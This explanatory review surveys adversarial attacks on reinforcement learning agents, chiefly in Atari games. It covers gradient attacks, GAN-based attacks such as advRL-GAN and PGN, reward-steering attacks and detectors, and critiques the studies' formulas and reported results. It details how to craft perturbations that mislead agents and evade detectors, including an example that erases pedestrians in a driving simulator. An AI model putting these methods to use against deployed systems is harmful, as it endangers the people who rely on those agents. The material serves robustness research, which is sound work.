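# Generative adversarial networks for attacking and protecting reinforcement learning agents

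## How can an agent's inputs be attacked, and what is a generative adversarial network?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. In modern systems, the agent usually chooses using a neural network that takes an input, such as a game screen, a camera image or a set of sensor readings, and outputs an action. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the input can make a well-trained agent act badly, and since 2017 researchers have studied how to produce such changes and how to defend against them.

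A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. One generates data, and the other learns to tell the generated data from real data. Researchers have used GANs to attack agents, by generating inputs and sometimes whole environments that make an agent fail, and to protect them, by building detectors that check an input before the agent acts on it.

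### An agent that plays Pong

The Atari game Pong is a convenient running example, and several early attack studies used it. The agent moves the right-hand paddle, the computer moves the left-hand one, and each side tries to keep the ball out of its own goal. The documentation for the standard research version, Farama's *Pong*, lists six actions and a colour screen of 210 by 160 pixels. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, checked each action by hand and found only three distinct effects: moving up, moving down and doing nothing.

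An observation is what the agent receives at one step, and it need not be the raw screen. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) gave their agents the last four screens, because a single still image would not show which way the Pong ball is moving. Each screen was 84 by 84 pixels, with brightness values between 0 and 1, so an observation contained 28,224 numbers. The policy is the learned rule that maps an observation to an action or to a probability for each action, and here it is a neural network. Winning a point brings a reward of +1 and losing one brings −1. The return is the total reward over an episode, which in Pong lies between −21 and 21 because a game runs to 21 points. During training, most algorithms discount later rewards, so a point now counts for more than one later in the game.

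The early attack studies repeatedly use three training algorithms. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the expected return from each available action and takes the action with the highest estimate. TRPO and A3C instead adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. This difference changes how an attacker computes a gradient.

### Changing the observation and leaving the world alone

Suppose the ball is dropping and the paddle has to move down. An attacker adds a small perturbation δ to the observation s, so the policy receives s + δ and outputs "up". The attack changes only the observation, so the game still computes the next screen from the ball's true position and the agent's wrong action, and the paddle misses.

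Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, turned this into a formal model. The attacker may replace s with any observation in a permitted set, usually those in which no number differs from the original by more than a budget ε. The policy acts on the replacement, while the environment moves on from the true state. The model also covers worst-case sensor error with no malicious attacker, as in their example of a car that drives into a wall because its GPS position is slightly off.

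Attacks can also change the environment itself, such as the friction of a surface or the speed of surrounding cars. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey by Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), treats these attacks on the dynamics as a separate family. Changing the environment alters everything that happens afterwards, whereas changing an observation has an effect only if it changes the policy's decision.

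How does an attacker find a δ that works? The simplest recipe is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, devised for image classifiers:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the input, θ is the network's weights, y is the correct answer and J is the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each number in the input, the direction in which a small change would increase the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every number moves up or down by exactly ε. Computing the gradient takes only one backward pass through the network.

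According to the 2014 paper, changes this small can affect the output because their effects add up across inputs. Suppose a single linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m. If every input moves by ε in the direction that raises the unit's output, the output rises by ε · m · n. For a Pong observation with n = 28,224, a weight size of 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the total is about 2.8, although the average input contributes only 0.0001. Zero-mean random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

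A policy has no "correct answer" to use for y, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the trained policy is good, treated its preferred action as correct, and changed the input to make that action less likely. A DQN always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so a tiny change to the input almost never changes the output, and the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. They therefore converted the DQN's estimates into probabilities, but only to compute the attack.

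They tested the method on four Atari games (Pong, Chopper Command, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and on agents from all three training algorithms. In many cases, ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more. Every algorithm produced vulnerable policies, and DQN's were the most vulnerable. The sample was small, with at most three policies per game and algorithm and ten episodes per result, but the pattern held across all the combinations. They also let the attack make large changes to a few pixels instead of tiny changes to all of them. In one Pong example, the best perturbation of this kind added a fake ball lower than the real one.

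A step of 0.001 is smaller than the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary 8-bit image (1/255, or about 0.004), so the altered observation becomes identical to the original when stored as such an image. This makes the attack invisible, but it presumably also means that an attacker who could only tamper with the stored screen could not carry out the attack, and would need access to the numbers after conversion.

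Like Huang and colleagues, Behzadan and Munir had shown that perturbed inputs mislead DQNs. Their January 2017 paper, *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, also used these inputs to interfere with an agent while it was still learning. Kos and Song, working independently, compared the fast gradient sign method with random noise on an A3C agent for Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel had little effect on the agent, while the fast gradient sign method harmed its performance at 0.001.

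Stronger attacks repeat the gradient step several times. With ten steps and a budget of 1/255, Zhang and colleagues reduced a DQN's score in Pong from a perfect 21 to −21, which means that it lost every point. An agent trained with attacked frames mixed into its data also scored −21 under attack. An agent penalised during training whenever a permitted perturbation could change its top action still scored 21 under the same attack. The protection was less complete in the game RoadRunner, where the score of an agent trained with one version of the defence fell from about 34,000 to about 20,400.

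### Why a policy is a different target from a classifier

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it produces a wrong label, and it has no effect on the next image. An agent's action, however, changes what happens next. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) points out that the damage should therefore be measured by the agent's return, since a wrong action matters only if it reduces reward now or later. The attacker must also decide which steps to attack, and an episode of L steps allows 2^L different schedules.

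In Pong, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle, because the agent has time to correct it, but the same mistake just before the ball arrives loses the point. To find such critical moments, Lin and colleagues measured the gap between the probabilities the policy assigned to its most and least preferred actions. They attacked only when the gap was large, reasoning that a strong preference means the choice matters. Across five Atari games, this did as much harm as attacking every frame, with about a quarter as many attacks.

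Kos and Song reached a similar result with a different method. Their attack perturbed frames only when the agent's estimate of future reward was high. This was very effective with about 120 perturbed frames per episode, while perturbing every tenth frame, about 125 in all, had little effect. They also found that computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between worked as well as computing one for every frame.

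The share of actions that an attack changes is a poor guide to how much harm it does. An attack could change a third of an agent's actions in Pong and barely affect the score if those actions did not matter.

Lin and colleagues' second attack steers the agent towards a state the attacker chooses, and it succeeded more than 70% of the time. It uses a generative model to predict future game screens. That model is not a GAN, and other models called "generative" in this literature may not be GANs either.

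### What the attacker has to know

The fast gradient sign method needs the gradient of the victim policy, the trained and fixed policy under attack. This makes it a white-box attack, which uses the victim's internal parameters or gradients, whereas a black-box attack uses only the victim's outputs.

Studies differ in how much of the agent's output the attacker can see: some reveal the probability of every action, others only the action taken. If a trial perturbation lowers the probability of "down" from 0.9 to 0.7, an attacker who sees the probabilities knows that the search is going the right way, but one who sees only the action learns nothing, because the action is still "down". Both kinds of search are slow. Schott and colleagues say that each perturbed observation typically takes hundreds to thousands of queries, which is a lot for an agent that acts many times a second.

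An attacker can avoid the queries by training a substitute model on the same task, computing the perturbation using the substitute's gradients, and applying it to the victim in the hope that it works there too. This is called a transfer attack. Huang and colleagues tested it with substitutes trained by the same algorithm as the victim but from a different random start, and with substitutes trained by a different algorithm. The attack weakened as the attacker knew less, but even across algorithms it significantly lowered the return in most games, especially with larger ε. They called both versions "black-box", though both assume that the attacker can use the victim's training environment, which is a strong assumption outside video games.

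These methods calculate each perturbation from scratch, or nearly so. An attacker can instead train a neural network once to output perturbations. The training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards the network can produce each attack in a single forward pass, without access to the victim's gradients. This gives attackers one reason to be interested in GANs.

### How a generative adversarial network works

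*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network as a way to produce new data that resemble a given set. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a sample G(z), such as an image of a Pong screen. The discriminator D takes a sample x, real or generated, and outputs the probability that x is real. The paper compares G and D to counterfeiters and police, who each improve because the other does.

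The two networks share one objective, which D tries to maximise and G to minimise:

V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first term is an average over real data and rises as D gives real samples values closer to 1. The second is an average over generated data and rises as D gives generated samples values closer to 0. G can affect only the second term, which it lowers by producing samples that D classifies as real. Training alternates between one or more updates of D and one update of G. G improves by following the gradient passed back through D, without direct access to the real data.

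For a fixed generator it is possible to work out the best discriminator exactly. Write p_data(x) for the density of real data at x, roughly how common such a sample is, and p_g(x) for the density of generated data. At each x, the discriminator's contribution to the objective is p_data(x) · log D + p_g(x) · log(1 − D). Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x))

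If the real density at some x is 0.3 and the generated density is 0.1, then D* is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, because three quarters of the samples at x are real. Other values do worse. The contribution to the discriminator's objective is about −0.225 at 0.75, compared with −0.277 at 0.5 and −0.262 at 0.9.

When the generator is perfect, the two densities are equal everywhere, so the formula gives D* = 1/2 for every sample. Even the optimal discriminator then does no better than chance, and the objective equals −log 4, the lowest value any generator can reach against it.

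The formula has two consequences for using a discriminator as a detector. First, D* is a ratio, so it does not measure how common a sample is. A very rare screen with densities of 0.0003 and 0.0001 also scores 0.75. Second, the formula is undefined where both densities are zero, and Goodfellow and colleagues note in their proof that the discriminator need not be defined there. A tampered observation that resembles neither the real data nor the generator's output may fall in that region, where the theory does not constrain its score.

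The theory also assumes that G and D can be any functions. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a review of optimisation methods, the usual convergence guarantees do not hold for actual neural networks. One common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output, such as Pong screens with the ball in the centre but never near a paddle. Another occurs early in training, when the generated samples are so poor that D rejects them with near certainty and the generator gets hardly any gradient to learn from. To remedy this, the 2014 paper proposed having G maximise log D(G(z)) instead.

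Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, replaced the discriminator with a critic f, which gives each sample an unrestricted score instead of a probability. The critic maximises E[f(x)] − E[f(G(z))] under a limit on how steeply the score may change between nearby samples. With the best possible critic, this difference equals, up to a constant factor, the Earth Mover distance, which *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) describes informally as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability mass. The distance shrinks smoothly as the generated data approach the real data, so the generator still gets a useful gradient when the two are far apart.

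The generator is the most useful part of a GAN for an attacker. It can be trained to output a perturbation δ that makes the victim policy perform worse, instead of a realistic image, as in the 2022 attack advRL-GAN. A defender can train a GAN on observations from normal operation and use it as a model of normal data. A detector then scores each new observation against that model and flags those that fit badly before the policy acts on them. In principle, this requires no examples of attacks.

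## How can a GAN create observations that mislead an agent?

GAN-based attacks began with image classifiers. In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) trained a GAN on ordinary images, along with a second network that maps an image back to its latent code, the list of numbers from which the generator would produce it. They searched for the nearest code whose image the classifier labelled differently. For example, the classifier labelled a handwritten 3 as a 2 once the bottom stroke was slightly thicker and the stroke above it slightly thinner. In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018) replaced the search with AdvGAN, which trains a generator to output a perturbation for a given image. Training uses the classifier's output, a discriminator that compares perturbed images with real ones, and a penalty on large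 changes. Once trained, AdvGAN produced 1,000 attacks in under 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.06 seconds for the fast gradient sign method.

Attacking an agent poses two further problems. Each perturbation can affect every later observation, and the environment returns only a reward, which gives the attacker no gradient to follow. In *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and Sun (2022) addressed both problems by making the attacker a reinforcement learning agent too. Their attack, advRL-GAN, receives the clean screen, chooses how to alter it, and gains reward whenever the victim loses reward. It is a full GAN, with both a generator and a discriminator.

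### How the parts connect

Take a Pong screen s in which the ball is dropping. A neural network F, the feature extractor, turns the screen into a latent code. The attack adds a perturbation δ to this code, and the generator G decodes the result into a new screen:

s̃ = G(F(s) + δ)

The victim policy receives s̃ instead of s and chooses an action. The game carries out that action and returns a reward and the next clean screen. The discriminator D learns to tell s from s̃. It is used only to train the other networks and has no effect on the game.

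AdvGAN adds its output to the original image, whereas advRL-GAN redraws the whole screen, so any error in the redrawing, such as a blurred ball, becomes part of the perturbation whether or not it helps the attack. Yu and Sun chose to perturb the latent code because earlier work on classifiers had found latent features easier to disturb than pixels.

Here δ is a vector of trainable numbers, not the output of a separate network, so the extractor and the generator must adapt the change to each screen. The attacker uses information about the victim during training, but afterwards needs only the clean screen and a way to replace it.

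### What the networks learn from

The extractor, δ and the generator jointly minimise

L_G = −E[D(s̃)] + 10 · L_adv + 0.1 · L_latent + 10 · L_norm

The first term comes from the Wasserstein GAN. The discriminator acts as the critic and learns to score clean screens higher than altered ones, while this term pushes the altered screens' scores up.

The pixel-distance term, L_norm = E[|s̃ − s|], penalises every difference between the altered screen and the clean one. The latent term, L_latent, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to penalise perturbed codes whose distribution departs from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1). The divergence is zero when the two distributions match. The latent term is meant to keep the codes in a region that the generator can decode into a plausible screen.

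The adversarial term, L_adv, should steer the victim towards its worst action. Suppose that on the clean screen the victim gives "down" a probability of 0.7, "stay" 0.2 and "up" 0.1. An attack that merely makes "down" less likely might leave the paddle where it is, which does less harm than moving it away from the ball. Yu and Sun therefore aim for "up", the action with the lowest probability. Their formula is

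L_adv = −E[Σᵢ p(aᵢ) · log π(s)]

where p(aᵢ) is 1 for the worst action and 0 for every other, and π is the attack's own policy, made up of F and δ.

As printed, this formula cannot work, because its value does not depend on which action is worst. The logarithm is the same for every action and the p(aᵢ) add up to 1, so the sum always equals log π(s). A standard loss of this kind would instead contain the victim's probability of choosing "up" when it receives s̃. Reducing that loss by ordinary gradient descent would require gradients from inside the victim, which would make this a white-box attack. The article does not explain how the worst action enters the update without those gradients, which leaves a gap in its claim that the method is black-box.

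The remaining training signal is the game's reward with its sign reversed, so each point that the victim loses in Pong earns the attack +1. To learn from this without a gradient from the game, Yu and Sun use REINFORCE, an algorithm that plays a whole episode and then makes its outputs more likely if the total reward was positive, or less likely if it was negative. The update follows

∇J = E[−Σₜ ∇log π(sₜ) · Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

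where R is the victim's reward and γ is the discount factor. The second sum is the same for every step of the episode. A perturbation that cost the victim a point therefore gets the same credit as one that had no effect, and the difference between them emerges only over many episodes.

REINFORCE adjusts the extractor and δ once per episode, while L_G updates the networks at every step. The generator learns only from L_G and gets no direct signal from the score.

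### How much it lowered the agents' returns

Yu and Sun trained the victim agents with A3C on six Atari games: Breakout, Pong, Chopper Command, Space Invaders, MsPacman and Qbert. They trained the attack for 800,000 steps. The article gives attack results for the first three games, averaged over ten trials, and puts the results for the other three in a supplement.

They compared advRL-GAN with six established methods, including the fast gradient sign method, a ten-step version of it, two methods that attack only some of the frames, and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation to search for a small perturbation that works. Each method ran once as a white-box attack and once as a transfer attack, using substitute policies with different network architectures. The table gives the victim's average return, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

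| Game | No attack | advRL-GAN | Strongest transfer attack | Strongest white-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 345.83 | 38.23 | 44.40 | 3.50 |
| Pong | 20.62 | −12.07 | 19.50 | −21.00 |
| Chopper Command | 3260 | 1766.7 | 1890 | 250 |

(For Pong, the article also lists −22 for one white-box method. That is below the lowest possible score and presumably a misprint.)

The attack removed 89% of the return in Breakout and 46% in Chopper Command, and it turned near-perfect wins in Pong into clear defeats. Pong is the strongest evidence for the method, because the transfer attacks there did almost nothing. In the other two games, the Carlini–Wagner transfer attack was nearly as effective, falling short by about six points in Breakout and about 120 in Chopper Command. Yu and Sun report no spread across trials, so both gaps could be due to chance. The Chopper Command average of 1766.7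 may also come from fewer than ten trials, because ten scores in whole hundreds would average to a multiple of 10, as most of the other averages for that game are.

A white-box attacker, who has the victim's gradients, could do more harm than advRL-GAN in all three games. Every white-box method did more harm in Chopper Command, but in Breakout advRL-GAN did more harm than several of them, including the ten-step gradient attack, which left the agent with a return of 58.3.

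Yu and Sun's comparison limited the transfer attacks to small changes. In Pong, the gradient attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.003, and Huang and colleagues had found that transfer attacks do more harm when larger changes are allowed. In the comparison's defence, advRL-GAN changed the Pong screens even less, by an average of 0.000155 per pixel value, compared with 0.00095 for the fast gradient sign method at its smaller setting.

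A small average change can still include large changes to a few numbers. In an observation of 28,224 numbers, the size that Huang and colleagues used, an average change of 0.000155 adds up to about 4.4, roughly the same as four or five pixel values going from black to white. Unlike the fast gradient sign method, advRL-GAN does not limit how much any one number can change, and the article does not report the largest change.

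The comparison also omits earlier attacks that use the victim's outputs. *Minimalistic Attacks* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2019) used only the observation and the action probabilities, and Sun, Yi and colleagues (2019) proposed black-box attacks that do not need the model's parameters. So it is unclear whether the GAN does better than a more direct method with the same access.

Yu and Sun were probably not the first to use reinforcement learning to train an attack on a deep reinforcement learning agent, although they believed they were. *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes SA-RL, a 2021 method that learns a black-box attack on the observations of simulated walking robots.

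### What the attacker needs from the victim

Training advRL-GAN requires the victim's least preferred action at every step, which an attacker cannot work out from the chosen actions alone. An observer who sees the Pong paddle move down, for example, cannot tell whether the agent ranked "up" or "stay" last. The attacker needs the action probabilities, as Qu and colleagues assumed, or at least a ranking of the actions, although Yu and Sun call the attack black-box. The adversarial term in training depends on this information, and without that term the Pong agent's return went back up to about 20.5.

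During training, the algorithm also queries the victim twice per step, first with the clean screen to find the worst action and then with the altered screen to see how the victim acts. A deployed agent receives one observation per step and acts on it, so the attacker would need a separate way to query the policy, which is close to having a copy of it.

At two queries per step, 800,000 steps require 1.6 million queries. At ten steps a second, the games alone would last about 22 hours, and the victim might play visibly badly for much of that time.

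The attacker also needs to know the victim's reward. Zheng and colleagues object to SA-RL's assumption that this is possible, because a deployed agent no longer uses its training reward and an outsider would have no reason to know it. Their own attack uses a simpler signal, whether the victim completed its task. The objection is weak for Atari, where the reward comes from a visible score. It would matter more for a robot whose training reward combines speed, balance and energy use.

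Although advRL-GAN needs no substitute policy, it requires long and fairly close access to the victim agent. The method would suit a developer testing an agent before release better than an outsider trying to attack one.

### Are the altered screens "semantically natural"?

Yu and Sun say that their altered screens are semantically more natural than those of other attacks. They support this with images of the difference between clean and altered screens. advRL-GAN changed the areas around the paddle and the ball in Breakout, the right-hand paddle in Pong, and the truck that the player protects in Chopper Command. The fast gradient sign method changed the whole screen in every game.

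These images show that the attack is selective, but they don't show that it is natural. Zhao and colleagues asked people to evaluate their altered examples, but Yu and Sun did not. Yu and Sun also remark that the altered screens look the same as the clean ones to a human. If that holds for every method in the comparison, visible quality gives no reason to call one method more natural than another.

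"Natural" also had a different meaning in the earlier work. The altered 3 had visibly different strokes but was still a digit that someone might have written. The equivalent in Pong would be a screen with the ball or the paddle in a different but possible position. The pixel-distance term in advRL-GAN discourages such changes.

In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) call a state valid if the agent could reach it under some policy, and realistic if it is close to a valid state. They define an altered state as changing the meaning if the valid state nearest to it differs from the true state.

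By these definitions, a Pong screen with faint marks near the paddle or faint noise all over it would probably count as realistic. Neither change would alter the meaning of the screen. Sun and colleagues built an attack that changes the meaning of what the agent sees. It uses a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. In a driving simulator, the attack erased the pedestrians from a crossing.

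They also ask whether an altered state could plausibly follow from the ones before it. A ball that jumps across the screen between two frames would fail this test even if each frame looked perfect. None of the loss terms in advRL-GAN compares a frame with earlier ones.

The agent's behavior can also reveal an attack. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *PGN* that image quality is a poor measure of stealth, since an onlooker will notice a Pong paddle that keeps moving away from the ball. They propose measuring the share of steps at which the agent takes the same action with and without the perturbation. Yu and Sun do not report this share for advRL-GAN, but it is probably low because advRL-GAN aims for the worst action at every step.

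### A later comparison

No exact replication of the original experiment appears to exist. The closest is *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which reran advRL-GAN as a baseline for its own attack. In black-box tests on A3C agents, advRL-GAN lowered the return from 384.52 to 45.28 in Breakout, from 21.00 to −11.36 in Pong and from about 3,864 to 1,906 in Chopper Command. All three results are close to the original ones. advRL-GAN also worked on agents trained with DQN, TRPO and PPO (another widely used algorithm), whose average returns in Pong fell to between −10.46 and −16.36.

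This agreement is encouraging but somewhat puzzling, because the two studies set up the attack differently. He and colleagues prepared every black-box attack on substitute policies and then transferred it to the victim, a step that Yu and Sun designed advRL-GAN to avoid. If the result is right, advRL-GAN transfers far better than the fast gradient sign method, which again left the Pong agents scoring above 18.

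It is unclear how closely the new version follows the original, because He and colleagues describe its training algorithm as TRPO in one place and REINFORCE in another. Their results for Qbert and Space Invaders are also hard to use, since the black-box averages match the white-box ones almost digit for digit.

They also tested advRL-GAN on agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' penalty, which had fully protected a Pong agent from a ten-step gradient attack. The penalty helped much less against advRL-GAN, and these agents' average scores ranged from −1.2 to −6.3. One possible reason is that the penalty prepares an agent for small changes to any of the numbers in an observation, whereas advRL-GAN may make large changes to a few of them.

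He and colleagues found that the screens from advRL-GAN scored well on structural similarity, which compares local patterns in two images, despite a considerable mean squared error. Mean squared error gives large differences extra weight, so a few strongly altered pixels could explain both results.

The attack was harder to detect than simpler ones, at least in Pong. Two detectors flagged 43% and 34% of its altered observations there, compared with 83% and 77% for the fast gradient sign method. In Seaquest, however, the first detector caught 65%. He and colleagues do not give false-alarm rates, so it is hard to know how useful either detector would be. A detector that flagged 43% of screens at random would also catch about 43% of the attacks.

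AdvGAN's speed advantage did not carry over to advRL-GAN, which took 14.2 milliseconds to alter a Pong screen, compared with 5.3 for the fast gradient sign method. He and colleagues attribute the difference to rebuilding the image. advRL-GAN can still alter about 70 observations a second.

Their own attack was stronger in most of the black-box comparisons. In Chopper Command, it reduced the four victims' scores to between 569 and 636, compared with 1,833 to 1,906 under advRL-GAN. Their attack uses a transformer, a network suited to sequences, to take earlier observations and perturbations into account, and has no discriminator.

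## Does a learned attack need the discriminator?

advRL-GAN uses its discriminator only in training, to push the altered screens towards looking like clean ones. Yu and Sun tested what it contributes by removing it, retraining the attack for the same number of steps and comparing the result with the full version. They also removed the three extra terms in the generator's loss, one at a time.

### What advRL-GAN loses without it

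Yu and Sun report the victim's return and the average change per pixel value as differences, subtracting the result of the full attack from the result without a component. An attacker wants both measures to be low, so a positive difference means that the full attack did better. In Pong, for example, the victim's return was −12.07 under the full attack. The difference from removing the discriminator was −8.6, so the victim scored about −20.7 without it, close to the worst possible result.

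The table gives pixel changes in ten-thousandths of the brightness range. The last column shows the results when Yu and Sun removed the pixel-distance term instead of the discriminator.

| Game | Return, no discriminator | Pixel change, no discriminator | Pixel change, no pixel-distance term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | +6.1 | +3.4 | +6.5 |
| Pong | −8.6 | +28.1 | +15.7 |
| Chopper Command | +266.6 | +56.7 | +49.7 |
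| Space Invaders | −551.0 | +423.6 | +8.1 |
| MsPacman | −526.7 | +65.5 | +17.5 |
| Qbert | +390.0 | +26.9 | +3.5 |

Removing the discriminator strengthened the attack in Pong, Space Invaders and MsPacman and weakened it in the other three games. Removing any of the loss terms weakened the attack in all six games, and in Pong each of those removals raised the victim's return back above 20.

But removing the discriminator made the perturbations larger in every game. In Pong, the average change rose about 19-fold. In Space Invaders, it rose by more than 4% of the brightness range, or about 11 levels in an 8-bit image, so the extra damage there may come from the much larger perturbations. In five of the six games, removing the discriminator increased the changes more than removing the term that penalises them directly, possibly because Atari screens contain large areas of flat colour, where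 a discriminator can easily detect stray marks.

The discriminator keeps the generated frames closer to real ones, but it adds another network to update at every training step and weakens the attack in three games.

The experiment doesn't show that a discriminator is the best way to keep the changes small. A heavier penalty on pixel distance might have worked as well. Yu and Sun do not report a comparison at equal perturbation size, but their other results allow a rough one. In Pong, the version without a discriminator changed the pixels about as much as the fast gradient sign method did at its larger setting. That method left the victim with 19.5 points when used as a transfer attack, so the size of the changes alone cannot explain the damage done by the version without a discriminator. In Breakout, the victim's return without the discriminator is about 44.3, nearly the same as under the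 Carlini–Wagner transfer attack, and advRL-GAN's small lead disappears.

Some of the differences may also reflect how well individual training runs went. For example, removing the pixel-distance term made the attack weaker everywhere, even though the term had restricted it.

A later attack keeps the discriminator but doesn't depend on it to limit the changes. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SEBA*, attacked agents that control simulated robots from images. Their generator minimises the average of

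−log D(s′) + λ · Q(s′, a)

where s′ is the altered image, a is the victim's action in response, and Q is the attacker's own estimate of the victim's future reward. The first term favours images that the discriminator classifies as real, and the second favours images that lead to low reward. Because the attacker trains Q, its gradients are available without access to the victim's internals. The attacker needs only the victim's actions and rewards, plus the environment to train in. A separate rule caps every pixel change at 8/255. On a task in which a simulated cheetah has to run, SEBA cut the return to 1.61, compared with 150.72 for a repeated gradient attack with white-box access.

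If a fixed cap can keep the changes small, a generator may not need a discriminator at all.

### Steering an agent towards another goal

Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, trained such a generator four years before advRL-GAN. They wanted the victim to pursue a reward the attacker chose, which is more ambitious than making it fail. Lin and colleagues had already steered agents towards a chosen state, but a reward can describe a goal the agent should keep pursuing.

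Their generator is an adversarial transformer network, a design other researchers introduced to attack classifiers. It is unrelated to the transformers used in language models. The network g takes the last four Pong screens, s, and outputs a perturbation g(s) of the same size. The victim, a DQN, receives s + g(s) and estimates the value of each action.

Tretschk and colleagues treated the generator and the victim together as one new DQN. They froze the victim's weights and trained the generator by ordinary Q-learning, the method behind DQN, on the attacker's reward. For each recorded step, training reduces the squared gap between the victim's output for the action taken, Q(s + g(s), a), and the target

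r_A + γ · max Q(next step)

where r_A is the attacker's reward and γ is the discount factor. The maximum is over the actions available at the next step. After training, the victim's outputs on perturbed screens approximate the attacker's future reward. The victim still takes the action with the highest value, but that is now the best action for the attacker's goal.

The second part of the target joins single perturbations into a plan. To send the ball to a particular spot, the paddle may have to start moving many frames before it meets the ball. A perturbation that causes this early movement earns no immediate reward, but it leads to a next step with a higher value, so it gets credit for the later hit.

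In the experiment, the attacker earned a point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's line. The eight victims were three ready-made agents from OpenAI, trained on 200 million frames each, and five that Tretschk and colleagues had trained on 80 million. Each victim had its own generator and played five runs of 40,000 frames. Without an attack, the victims scored about 100 of these centre hits per run by accident. Under attack they scored far more, about as many as five new agents that had learned this goal from scratch. The paper gives the attacked totals only in a plot.

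The baseline attack used one of the five new agents to choose an action for the victim, then used the fast gradient sign method to perturb the screen so that the victim would take it. On the five home-trained victims, the baseline induced the chosen action 86–95% of the time and did about as well as the generator. On the OpenAI agents, it succeeded only 49–61% of the time, and the generator did clearly better. Tretschk and colleagues suggest that this may be because the generator is trained jointly with its victim. It can learn which actions it is able to induce and adopt a strategy that doesn't depend on the others, whereas the baseline's actions are chosen without regard to the victim.

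A layer at the end of the generator limits the changes in place of the discriminator, scaling down any perturbation whose Euclidean norm exceeds a budget. The standard budget of about 2.8 allows a change of about 0.017 to each of the 28,224 numbers, or a switch from black to white in about eight of them. Tretschk and colleagues say that such perturbations are visible but would not interfere with a human player. Results varied more with larger budgets, probably because training became unstable.

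This control over the victim requires a lot of access. Training passes gradients through the victim's network, so the attack is white-box until the generator is finished. The generator also trains in the victim's own training environment for more than 40 million frames.

### PGN, a "GAN-based" attack without a discriminator

Li and colleagues describe PGN, their perturbation generation network, as based on a GAN and an autoencoder (a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it). They built one version as an autoencoder and another that resembles the generator of a GAN. Neither has a discriminator. Both minimise

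L = 0.01 · L_x + L_y + L_c

where L_x is the Euclidean distance between the clean and the altered observation, and L_c adds a penalty once the norm of the perturbation exceeds 0.1. The remaining term, L_y, is meant to make the victim, again a DQN, choose badly.

In the targeted attack, L_y pushes the victim toward its lowest-valued action. Suppose the values are 0.7 for "down", 0.2 for "stay" and 0.1 for "up". PGN replaces the value of "up" with ten times the highest value, which is 7, and rescales the three numbers to add up to 1. The result is about 0.89 for "up", 0.09 for "down" and 0.03 for "stay". The generator then learns perturbations that bring the victim's output close to these numbers. The other actions keep their original order, which is meant to avoid unnecessary changes.

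The untargeted attack aims only to change the value of the agent's preferred action, and its loss, as printed, rewards a change in either direction. If the agent already prefers "down", the loss would reward a perturbation that makes "down" look even better, even though the paddle would still move down.

The results below are for the autoencoder version, averaged over ten episodes. PGD is a gradient attack that takes 50 gradient steps per observation here. The percentages are action consistency ratios, which Li and colleagues use to measure stealth. This ratio is the share of time steps on which the perturbation leaves the victim's action unchanged.

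| Game | No attack | PGD | Targeted PGN | Untargeted PGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | −21 (6.6%) | −21 (8.8%) | −21 (3.9%) |
| MsPacman | 2155 | 222 (0%) | 210 (0%) | 2144 (98.6%) |
| Space Invaders | 719 | 179 (0%) | 285 (32.6%) | 499.5 (96.7%) |
| Qbert | 5460 | 35 (0%) | 125 (11.9%) | 4390 (97.7%) |

Targeted PGN did roughly as much harm as PGD. The untargeted version worked in Pong but had little effect in MsPacman and Qbert. Its GAN-based variant failed even in Pong, where the victim still won with 13.6 points. The loss may be the cause, since it can be satisfied without changing the action.

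A high consistency ratio may only mean that the attack isn't working, as Li and colleagues point out themselves. They also write that targeted PGN always has a higher ratio than the older attacks, although the autoencoder version scored 0% in MsPacman. Even its 8.8% in Pong means that the paddle received a different command on more than nine steps in ten. (Some of those commands may have had the same effect, because Pong's six actions do only three different things.)

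The comparison leaves out the attacks that would probably score best. Every method in it perturbed every frame, whereas Lin and colleagues' timed attack needed to perturb only about a quarter of them. The actions on the other frames would stay the same, so its consistency ratio would be about 75% or higher.

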